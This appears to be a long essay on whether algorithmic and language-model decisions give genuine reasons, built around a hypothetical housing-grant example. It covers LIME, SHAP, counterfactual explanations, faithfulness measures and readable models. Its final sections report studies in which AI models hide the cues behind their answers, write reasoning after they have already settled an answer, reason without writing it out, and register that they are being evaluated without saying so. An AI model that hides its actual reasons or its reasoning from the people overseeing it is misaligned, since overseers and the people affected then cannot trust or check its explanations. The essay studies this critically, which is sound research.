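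Chrisman (2022), in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, calls this virtue discursive integrity. People have it when they take responsibility for what they say and are ready to justify or modify it when others are unconvinced. Someone who meets every objection with "it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lacks this integrity. Conversely, Chrisman knows philosophers who will defend a claim endlessly without making it clear whether they believe it. But people with power must also act on what they say. Chrisman mentions another philosopher's example of a politician who justifies his claims well and retracts them when he meets a good objection, but never acts on them. A housing office that apologised for every mistake in its letters but never reopened a case would resemble him.

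Elster's mechanism also depends on people expecting to have to explain themselves. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that people expect judges to deliberate more carefully and follow legal rules more strictly when they have to write reasons. A caseworker who drafts her letter before she decides might realise that she has no good reason to refuse. But a model's score is the same whether or not someone will later have to defend it. If a program then fills in the letter, no one in the office has to think about the reason.

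### A group at odds with its own reasons

It is hard to hold a group to its reasons if the group as a whole has none that support its decision. Pettit shows how this can happen even when every member is consistent. The employees of an employee-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious and the protection would be effective, and otherwise to keep the pay rise. Three of them judge as follows.

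| Worker | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure be effective? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A and C think the danger is serious, and B and C think the measure would work. Only C thinks both, so only C favours giving up the pay rise. The workers keep the rise by two votes to one if they vote on it directly, but give it up if they vote on the two premises and accept the conclusion that follows. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) points out that it can arise in any group of three or more whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones, and that the voting method then determines the outcome.

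Suppose the group votes directly on the pay rise and keeps it. A worker who thinks this reckless asks what the group believes about the danger and the remedy, and finds that the majority agrees with her on both, so she has nothing left to refute. Pettit concludes that such a group is not conversable, meaning that outsiders cannot reason with it effectively. He prefers a vote on the premises, even though it can commit a group to a conclusion most members reject.

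That preference may make the group somewhat less accurate. Pettit and Wlodek Rabinowicz calculated how often each method gives the right answer, and tentatively found that a direct vote does better if it does not matter why the group is right. Suppose, for example, that each of three people independently has a two-thirds chance of being right about each premise, and that all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. A direct vote then gives the right conclusion 78.3 per cent of the time, and a vote on the premises 77.4 per cent.

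The ranking of the two methods changes if the group has to be right for the right reasons. When people vote on the premises, the majority is right about both 54.9 per cent of the time. When they vote directly on the conclusion, a correct result has sound reasons behind it only if at least two of the three people are each right about both premises, and the chance of that is 41.7 per cent. A designer who cared only about accuracy might therefore choose direct voting, which leaves the group less able to explain its decision.

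### Three models that vote

The same thing could happen with models. In a hypothetical example, the city runs three models on each application and follows the majority. Its policy is to pay a grant if the tenant would otherwise lose her home and the grant would save her tenancy. Model A predicts that she would lose her home but that the grant would not save the tenancy. Model B predicts that the grant would save the tenancy but that she would keep her home without it. Model C predicts that both conditions are met. Two models output a refusal and one an approval, so the city refuses the grant.

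A program now generates an explanation by reporting what most of the models found on each point. In her refusal letter, the tenant reads that she would lose her home without help and that a grant would save her tenancy. Both statements accurately describe the majority's findings, but together they make the case for paying her.

A report on each model separately would serve her better. If she could show that Model A was wrong about her tenancy, and the city corrected that finding, Models A and C would both be in her favour and she would get the grant. That might work with three models, but she could not contest the findings of several hundred. Pettit wants large groups to answer as a whole for much the same reason.

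The illustration shows that an explanation can be accurate about every part of a system and still support the opposite of what the system decided. It does not indicate how often this happens in practice, because real systems seldom contain such clearly separated premises. The decision trees in a random forest, like the one the Allegheny researchers tested, divide cases by features such as the rent owed or the number of past evictions, and do not return separate findings about need and effectiveness.

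### Keeping the decision and changing the reason

Pettit allows that a conclusion can sometimes take priority over its premises. He discusses a court that must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Each ground loses two to one, yet two of the three judges think the prisoner should have a retrial. Pettit agrees that it would be implausible to deny him one. He suggests that the judges could treat their majority for a retrial as more compelling than their votes on the grounds, and revise one of those votes.

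The court would then accept a ground partly because it supports a conclusion the judges had already reached. That looks like the rationalisation the guidance condition is supposed to prevent. But the judges would have to stand by the revised ground. Pettit points out that every group builds a record of past judgments that limits what it can consistently decide later, much as a party's promises to cut taxes limit what it can promise to spend. A group that changed a premise whenever it disliked the result would soon contradict itself.

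The city could do the same with its three models. A panel might read the tenant's file, conclude that a grant would not save her tenancy because her rent exceeds her income, and uphold the refusal for that reason. It would then have to refuse other tenants whose rent exceeds their income, or explain why their cases differ. If she showed that the panel had misread her rent, it would have to award her the grant.

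The guidance condition is therefore too strict if it requires the stated reason to have produced the model's original output. A reason that had no effect on the score can still justify the refusal if people with authority over the case have examined it, made the refusal depend on it and accepted its consequences for other cases. The reason then guides the panel's decision to uphold the refusal. Defenders of the strict view can still object that the city turned the tenant away before it could name a reason, and that this is the wrong way to treat her even if it finds a good reason by Friday. They can add that most refused tenants will never get a panel.

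The concession helps post-hoc explanations only if someone adopts the reasons they offer. An explanation program can suggest a reason to the panel, as a junior clerk might, and the reason could be good even if it is wrong about the model. But if the program puts a fact into a letter and nobody considers whether it justifies a refusal, nobody has adopted it as a reason. The tenant then has at best a constructed reason, and the city has promised her nothing by giving it.

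Adoption can also allow improper grounds to affect decisions. Suppose again that the model gives lower scores to tenants from one neighbourhood, and that the panel cites arrears whenever one of them complains. If the panel applied the arrears rule to everyone, tenants from elsewhere with equal arrears would lose their grants too, and the neighbourhood would stop making a difference. But those tenants received grants, so they have no reason to complain. Unless the panel reviews grants as well as refusals, it may never notice that it is applying the rule to only one neighbourhood.

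## What do post-hoc explanation methods report, and how accurate are they?

Post-hoc explanations differ in how often they correctly identify what lowered the tenant's score, partly because they use different methods. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one case. SHAP divides a score among the facts in the file. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the file that would have reversed the decision.

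A simplified version of the city's model is enough to show how each method works. Suppose a hundred people apply. The threshold for a grant is still 0.50, but the score depends only on whether an applicant's file records rent arrears and whether it records a recent move.

| Facts in the file | Applicants | Approval score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0.80 | Grant |
| Arrears only | 20 | 0.70 | Grant |
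| Recent move only | 30 | 0.60 | Grant |
| Both | 10 | 0.20 | Refusal |

The tenant's file records both facts, so she scores 0.20. Arrears alone take 0.10 off the top score of 0.80, and a recent move alone takes off 0.20, but together they take off 0.60. Statisticians call this extra effect of a combination an interaction. Anyone with the table could see that the city refuses only people who have both facts against them. But nobody could write out such a table for the 7,000 or so features in the Allegheny model, so an explanation program has to work from a sample of its rows.

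### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME is model-agnostic because it only submits inputs to the model and records the outputs, so it needs no access to the inside of the model.

The program makes altered copies of the tenant's file by deleting facts at random, and has the model score each copy. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. It then looks for the weighted sum *g* that best imitates the model *f* on these copies, which means the one that makes this total as small as possible:

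Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *z* is a copy and π(*z*) is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight at exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They also limit how many facts *g* may use so that people can read it. Researchers call *g* a surrogate model.

With two facts there are only four possible files. Suppose the program gives the tenant's actual file a weight of 1, each copy without one of the facts a weight of ½, and the copy without either a weight of ¼. The best surrogate is then

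*g* = 0.93 − 0.30 × arrears − 0.40 × move

where "arrears" and "move" equal 1 if the file records the fact and 0 if it does not. A letter with room for one reason would cite the move. The surrogate gives the tenant 0.23, which is close to her real score of 0.20. It gives 0.93 to an applicant with neither fact, whose real score is 0.80, because the weights make errors on dissimilar files matter less. Babic and colleagues compare this to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and cannot follow it everywhere.

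The figures depend on how the user sets the weights. If all four files counted equally, the program would report −0.25 for arrears and −0.35 for the move. When there are too many possible copies to score them all, the program scores a random sample, so the same file could produce somewhat different explanations on different runs. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

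### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents a different method, called SHAP. It uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain or cost among several people.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the formula with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and Bob adds another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and Alice adds $5. Each person's fair share is the average of what they add in the two orders, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

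SHAP treats the facts in a file as the passengers and the score as the fare. For a model with *n* facts, the share of fact *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> (*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The sum covers every set *S* of facts other than *i*, *s* is the number of facts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only those facts. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

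For the tenant, the calculation can start from an applicant with neither fact, who scores 0.80. Adding the arrears first lowers the score by 0.10, and adding them after the move lowers it by 0.40, so their average share is −0.25. Adding the move first lowers the score by 0.20, and adding it after the arrears lowers it by 0.50, so its average share is −0.35. The two shares add up to the whole drop from 0.80 to 0.20.

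Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The shares must add up to the score, a missing fact must get a share of zero, and a fact's share must not fall when the model changes so that the fact contributes more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values under one particular choice of weights. But the shares also depend on what a file is assumed to look like when a fact is "missing", and the proof does not determine which assumption is correct.

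If the program starts instead from an applicant who has moved recently but has no arrears, the starting score is 0.60. The tenant has also moved recently, so the move's share is 0. The arrears account for the entire drop from 0.60 to 0.20, so their share is −0.40. Both calculations are correct, but the main reason for the refusal changes from the move to the arrears because the first calculation compares the tenant with someone who has a clean file and the second with someone who has also just moved.

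Lundberg and Lee's method starts from the average prediction, which is 0.66 for the hundred applicants. A common shortcut is to have the program fill in missing facts from the other applicants' files as though the facts were independent. This gives the arrears −0.22 and the move −0.24, so the move is again the main reason, but by a small margin. If ten of the applicants with clean files had also moved recently, the arrears would get −0.235 and the move −0.205. The arrears would then be the main reason, although nothing about the tenant or the model had changed.

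### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed leaving the model's workings aside and telling people what would have changed the result. Such a statement has the form: the score was *p* because certain facts had certain values, and if those values had been different and everything else the same, the score would have been *p*′. The program searches for an altered file *x*′ that keeps this total small:

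λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises files whose score is far from the target *y*′, and the second penalises files far from the real one, *x*. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes this as the standard approach in machine learning for helping decision subjects understand a decision and change later ones.

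The tenant has two counterfactuals that each change one fact. Without the arrears she would have scored 0.60, and without the recent move 0.70. Either score would have been enough for the grant. If the distance *d* counts altered facts, the two are tied, and the program might pick whichever it finds first. If *d* treats a past move as harder to change than a debt, the program picks the one about the arrears. Huang and Grote note that people dispute whether similarity between files can be sensibly defined. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may mention only facts they cannot change.

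Unlike a surrogate, a counterfactual is exactly true of the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the altered file. But it leaves a lot out. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision about that person, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

The tenant might therefore receive a letter about her move or a letter about her arrears, each based on a correct calculation. Both facts counted against her, so a letter that gives only one is incomplete. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, count this lack of uniqueness among the main defects of post-hoc explanations. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for separate features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features,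 and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the tenant's case, the move and the arrears would get a joint score of −0.60.

### Does the reason work as a rule?

Because reasons are general, as Schauer points out, the reason given in the letter can be tested against other cases. If the letter cites the recent move, one can check what happened to everyone else who had moved. Forty of the hundred applicants had recently moved, and the city refused ten of them, so "recent move" correctly predicts refusal a quarter of the time. Thirty applicants had arrears, and the city refused a third of them. Ten had both arrears and a recent move, and the city refused all ten.

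Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned this idea into two measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Sufficiency is the probability that another case gets the same decision, given that the explanation is true of it. Consistency is the probability that another case gets the same decision, given that it receives the same explanation. Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah", and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra. If the program gives a different label to another photograph with a zebra in it, sufficiency falls, but consistency falls only if the zebra is also the explanation for that second label.

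The tenant's letter has a sufficiency of 0.25. Its consistency depends on who else gets a letter. If the city writes only to people it has refused, everyone who receives the explanation "recent move" has the same outcome, so consistency is 1. If the city instead writes to all hundred applicants and names whichever fact lowered each score the most, the thirty successful applicants who had moved get the same explanation as the ten it refused, and consistency for the tenant drops to 0.25. The average over all hundred is still 0.85, because the explanations fit the successful applicants well. An office that published only the average would hide how poorly its explanations fit the refused applicants, who are the most likely to need them.

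Shortening an explanation can also make it less faithful. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, since two people with identical lists of shares must have identical scores. LIME has no such guarantee. SHAP's guarantee applies only to the full list of shares, so it doesn't cover a refusal letter that names only the top fact.

The full list creates a different problem, because hardly anyone else receives the same one. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated SHAP's consistency on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their estimate was only 0.02, because an explanation that occurs only once has no match to compare it with. The estimate rose to 0.95 when they rounded the shares coarsely, and was 0.15 when they kept only the order of the features. On a heart-disease dataset, no rounding or simplification they tried produced an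 estimate above 0.48.

They also tested explanations that highlight words in film reviews, for a model that judged whether a review was favourable. A program that knew the model's weights and highlighted the most influential word reached a sufficiency of 0.71. Anchors, a method that looks for a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same output, reached 0.61. Highlighting the first word of every review reached 0.48. One word was often not enough to determine the output, even when it was chosen with full knowledge of a simple model.

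Faithfulness also depends on the people the model is applied to. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult records into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent method in one (0.93) and SHAP in the other (0.89). In the rent example, if the thirty applicants who had only moved had never applied, "recent move" would have been a perfect rule for refusals, even though the model and the letter would have been the same. A city that buys an explanation program therefore cannot rely on tests done elsewhere.

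### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

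Most of the data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues built measures from these answers. One is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank or the same direction in both. They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets.

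One dataset held seven features for each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For a neural network trained on these records, ten of the fifteen pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement was higher on the measure that compares only top-five lists, but any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on records of loan applicants, which had twenty features, and still more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, while two other methods that score single pixels produced almost unrelated rankings.

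Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

These rates describe the models and software of 2022, and newer tools may do better or worse. But some disagreement will remain even with better software, because calculations can measure different things, as the two SHAP calculations for the tenant do. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that any of the explanations is false, but it does let an official who runs several methods choose the reason she likes best.

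*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. If LIME and SHAP both attributed the decision to the tenant's move, the city would still have paid thirty other people who had moved.

### What a feature's share leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that readers can be badly wrong if they take a large negative share for arrears to mean that paying off some of the debt would help, which is the natural reading.

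Suppose the score depends only on how many months' rent the tenant owes, and she owes two. One model gives 0.80 for no arrears, 0.65 for one month and 0.45 for two. Another gives 0.80, 0.30 and 0.45. With an applicant who owes nothing as the baseline, SHAP gives the arrears a share of −0.35 in both models, because its shares must add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. If the tenant paid off one month, her score would rise to 0.65 under the first model and she would get the grant, but under the second it would fall to 0.30. A learned formula can contain a dip like this even though no official would have put it there.

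The general theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose shares add up in this way and which treats features separately when the model does. Imagine someone who sees only the shares and must decide whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. If the model could be any of a sufficiently rich class, which includes ordinary neural networks, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of answering correctly when the score falls and when it rises. Tossing a coin does equally well. The same limit applies to deciding whether the score responds to the feature at all.

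The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on a city's model. It also does not apply to linear models, or to facts with only two possible values, as in the table of a hundred applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, five of them tables of facts, including one on credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, took twenty cases, and compared the answers inferred from the shares with what happened when they altered the inputs. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but did no better than chance on the images.

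Their remedy is to test the model directly, by changing a feature many times and recording the scores to see whether it matters. For ten features and a model whose output cannot jump too sharply, about 20,000 queries would detect an influential feature more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A city could easily do this with its own model, but the tenant could do it only if the city let her.

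### Reasons for either decision

People who control a model and its explanations can also make the explanations misleading. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) measured how far an organisation could justify its decisions with reasons that were simple, relevant and consistent with public records.

The study used the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. It set aside 1,235 cases as decisions to defend and used the rest as the public record. A usable reason named up to three facts about the defendant's charge or criminal history, and past defendants with those facts had to be significantly more or less likely to reoffend than defendants in general. Reasons could not include age, sex or race. The program tried every combination without correcting for the number of attempts, so some combinations would have passed by chance.

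For 850 of the 1,235 defendants (69 per cent), the program found a usable reason for calling them high-risk and another for calling them low-risk, so the organisation could defend whichever decision a model made about them.

Zhou and Joachims then used the program to defend four decision systems. One relied on the original COMPAS predictions, and another sorted defendants by race. A third used knowledge of who had reoffended to label everyone correctly, and the last assigned labels at random.

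| Decision system | Decisions with a supporting reason | Sufficiency of the reasons | Sufficiency if reasons may mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sorted by race | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Always correct | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The racist system could give a respectable reason for 88 per cent of its decisions, so a defendant who saw only his own case would have had almost no chance of noticing that it was racist. Auditors who collected everyone's reasons would have found many contradictions, but they would have found nearly as many under the system that was always correct. Short reasons leave out so much that they often conflict with other decisions even when nobody is hiding anything. The racist system stood out only when Zhou and Joachims allowed race to be included in the reasons and compared the results. Auditors could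 make that comparison from the files and decisions, without any official explanations.

The program drew its reasons from statistics about past cases rather than from LIME or SHAP, so the experiment does not show how often those methods mislead people. It bears more directly on the claim that good reasons are enough to justify a decision. A caseworker who searches a file for reasons to refuse will usually find some, and would usually have found reasons to approve if they had looked for those instead.

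### What a local explanation can do well

Ribeiro and colleagues hold that a LIME explanation must at least match how the model behaves near the case in question, but they do not claim that it describes the whole model. They admit that if the model is irregular even near that case, there may be no simple formula that matches it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. A city could print this figure in its letters, although few tenants would know how to interpret it.

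A local explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94 per cent of the time. LIME revealed a fault that was not visible in the accuracy figure, which was that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

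Developers can use clues like this even if many reveal no fault, because they can investigate further and retrain the model. The tenant has one letter about one decision, and if that letter misidentifies what counted against her, the method's success at finding faults elsewhere doesn't help her.

Some local explanations are also accurate as rules for other people. For a 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult records, Anchors produced a rule with conditions on education, capital gains and one other field. The rule applied to 1,690 people, and the model made the same prediction for 98 per cent of them. Unlike a list of weights, such a rule makes clear whom it applies to. The city could similarly give the tenant a local, short and entirely accurate explanation by writing that it refused her because she had both arrears and a recent move, and that it refuses everyone with both.

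### Readable models instead

Rudin thinks organisations should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the organisation could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and people cannot tell whether their own case is one of those.

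This argument is strong against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it doesn't show that every post-hoc explanation is false. For example, "Without the arrears, you would have scored 0.60" is exactly true of the tenant and much shorter than the model.

More worryingly, Rudin points out that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so COMPAS may have used only those. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. A letter based on a surrogate could cite a fact that the model never used.

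Readable models have practical advantages too. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects many don't know this. A readable model would make the omission obvious. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the 130 or more entries COMPAS needs, over half of all defendants will have at least one error in their files. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. The large gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

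In the rent example, the city could replace its model with the rule "refuse anyone with both arrears and a recent move" and reach the same hundred decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, an organisation must prove that no readable model is about as accurate before using an opaque one. This requirement would probably keep opaque models out of most such decisions.

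Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to build readable models, since nobody will pay much for three short rules. Researchers also learn to build neural networks more often than readable models. Babic and colleagues add that a good readable model can be hard to find and may not exist. Babic and Cohen think that in medicine and some other fields, requiring a readable model would sometimes mean accepting a less accurate system. They would still rather accept that loss of accuracy openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

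The proposal to replace opaque models with readable ones is weakest for images and free text, where opaque models have their clearest advantage. Rudin reports that researchers have built some readability into image models without losing accuracy, but a housing office could not expect three rules to replace a model that takes account of what tenants write about their circumstances.

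## Can reasons written by a language model count as the reasons for its decision?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could take account of what tenants write about their circumstances and write the refusal letters. It has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. If the city gives it a tenant's file and the rent fund's policy, it can return a decision with reasons, so the city needs no separate program to explain the result.

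A language model's explanation might say that the tenant is two months behind on her rent and that a single grant would probably not save her tenancy, where a list of SHAP shares would give "recent move: −0.35". The model's explanation connects a fact about her to the fund's purpose, as a normative reason should, and a caseworker could sign it unchanged. But a model trained on many official letters could write it whether or not the arrears affected the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) credits language models with generating rationales but not with explaining decisions, because a rationale can convince readers without identifying what produced the decision.

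### Before the answer or after it

A language model produces each word from all the text so far, including its own earlier words. If it writes that the tenant's rent exceeds her income and then writes "refuse", the sentence about her rent is part of the input that produced the refusal. Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before its answer a "chain of thought". Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, often in a separate text that the user may never see.

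Reasons that the city requests after the refusal cannot have guided it. The model's input now contains the file and the word "refuse", and the model generates text that fits both. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that this is a separate computation, which is not guaranteed to use whatever produced the answer. The resulting text may give the actual grounds or a plausible story constructed from the answer alone.

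Reasons written before the answer may not have guided it either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on "reasoning theater", in which models' internal activity showed that they had settled on an answer early but went on writing out reasoning. A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting Claude models' chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If the city changed "two months behind" to "fully paid up" in the model's reasoning and the model still refused the grant, the refusal probably did not depend on the arrears.

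Asking a language model for reasons can also change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave language models choices between risky options and found that most ordinary conversational models chose more like a textbook rational agent when they had to give a one-sentence explanation. Four of the seven reasoning models hardly changed. If a city uses a model to decide a tenant's case without asking for reasons, then runs the file again with a request for reasons when the tenant complains, it may explain a different decision from the one it first made.

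### Planting a cue

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its stated ones, so researchers supply a reason themselves. They put a question to the model, then put it again with an added cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the cue made the difference, and check whether the model's reasoning admits it. The usual measure is

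faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the cue's influence ÷ all switched answers

The city could test its own model in this way. Suppose it ran a thousand files with and without the name of the tenant's neighbourhood, and adding the name turned forty grants into refusals. If ten of the refusal letters mentioned the neighbourhood, the rate would be 25 per cent. The other thirty would omit the fact that changed the decision, even if their reasons sounded sensible.

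Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version they gave the models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and in another they suggested an answer. On thirteen sets of reasoning problems, these cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue. On questions about social stereotypes, the models also justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

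Those models did not have the long training in written reasoning that later ones received. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two of these later models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in an explanation did not show that it was complete.

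Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model checked the reasoning in these cases for an acknowledgement of relying on the cue, and found one in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the cue.

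| What the cue told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning admitted relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

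These rates are higher than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young attributes this partly to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an admission. The standard makes a large difference, since a second method, which mostly searched for telltale phrases, put the rate for the professor cue at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A chain of thought can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent analysis. A refusal letter could similarly mention the tenant's neighbourhood without admitting that it counted against her.

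Decision subjects are also likely to see less of a model's output than Young did. A keyword search found a reference to the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt had only told the models to select an answer, so a short reply might omit the cue along with everything else. Either way, a city that sends tenants only the final text withholds the more informative document.

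The results are worse when the reasons come after the decision. Eftekharizadeh told small open models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three of them between 64 and 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. The three models in the main comparison had at most about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the exact rates may not carry over to the model a city would buy.

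In some cases, a cue might work by drawing attention to good arguments. The professor's opinion could lead the model to look for considerations in favour of an option, and those considerations could then produce the answer. The written reasons would then have guided the decision. But the cues in Young's study pointed only to wrong answers, so the considerations were usually bad ones. The explanation would also still omit the cue, without which the model would have answered differently.

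### Reasoning that stays off the page

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model cannot solve a problem without it, just as a person who needs paper for a long calculation has to write down the steps that matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, has found that this safeguard is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the evidence. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

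According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

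Forty minutes of competition mathematics is hard to compare with casework, but checking a tenant's file against a page of policy probably takes fewer hidden steps. A current model could therefore decide her application without writing anything down, and any reasoning it did write would be optional. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The city can no longer argue that the reasons in a letter must be true because the model had to write them to reach its decision, though none of this shows that they are false.

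Researchers are trying to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being evaluated when its output did not mention this, and other methods supported the finding. Lindsey considers this kind of translation promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

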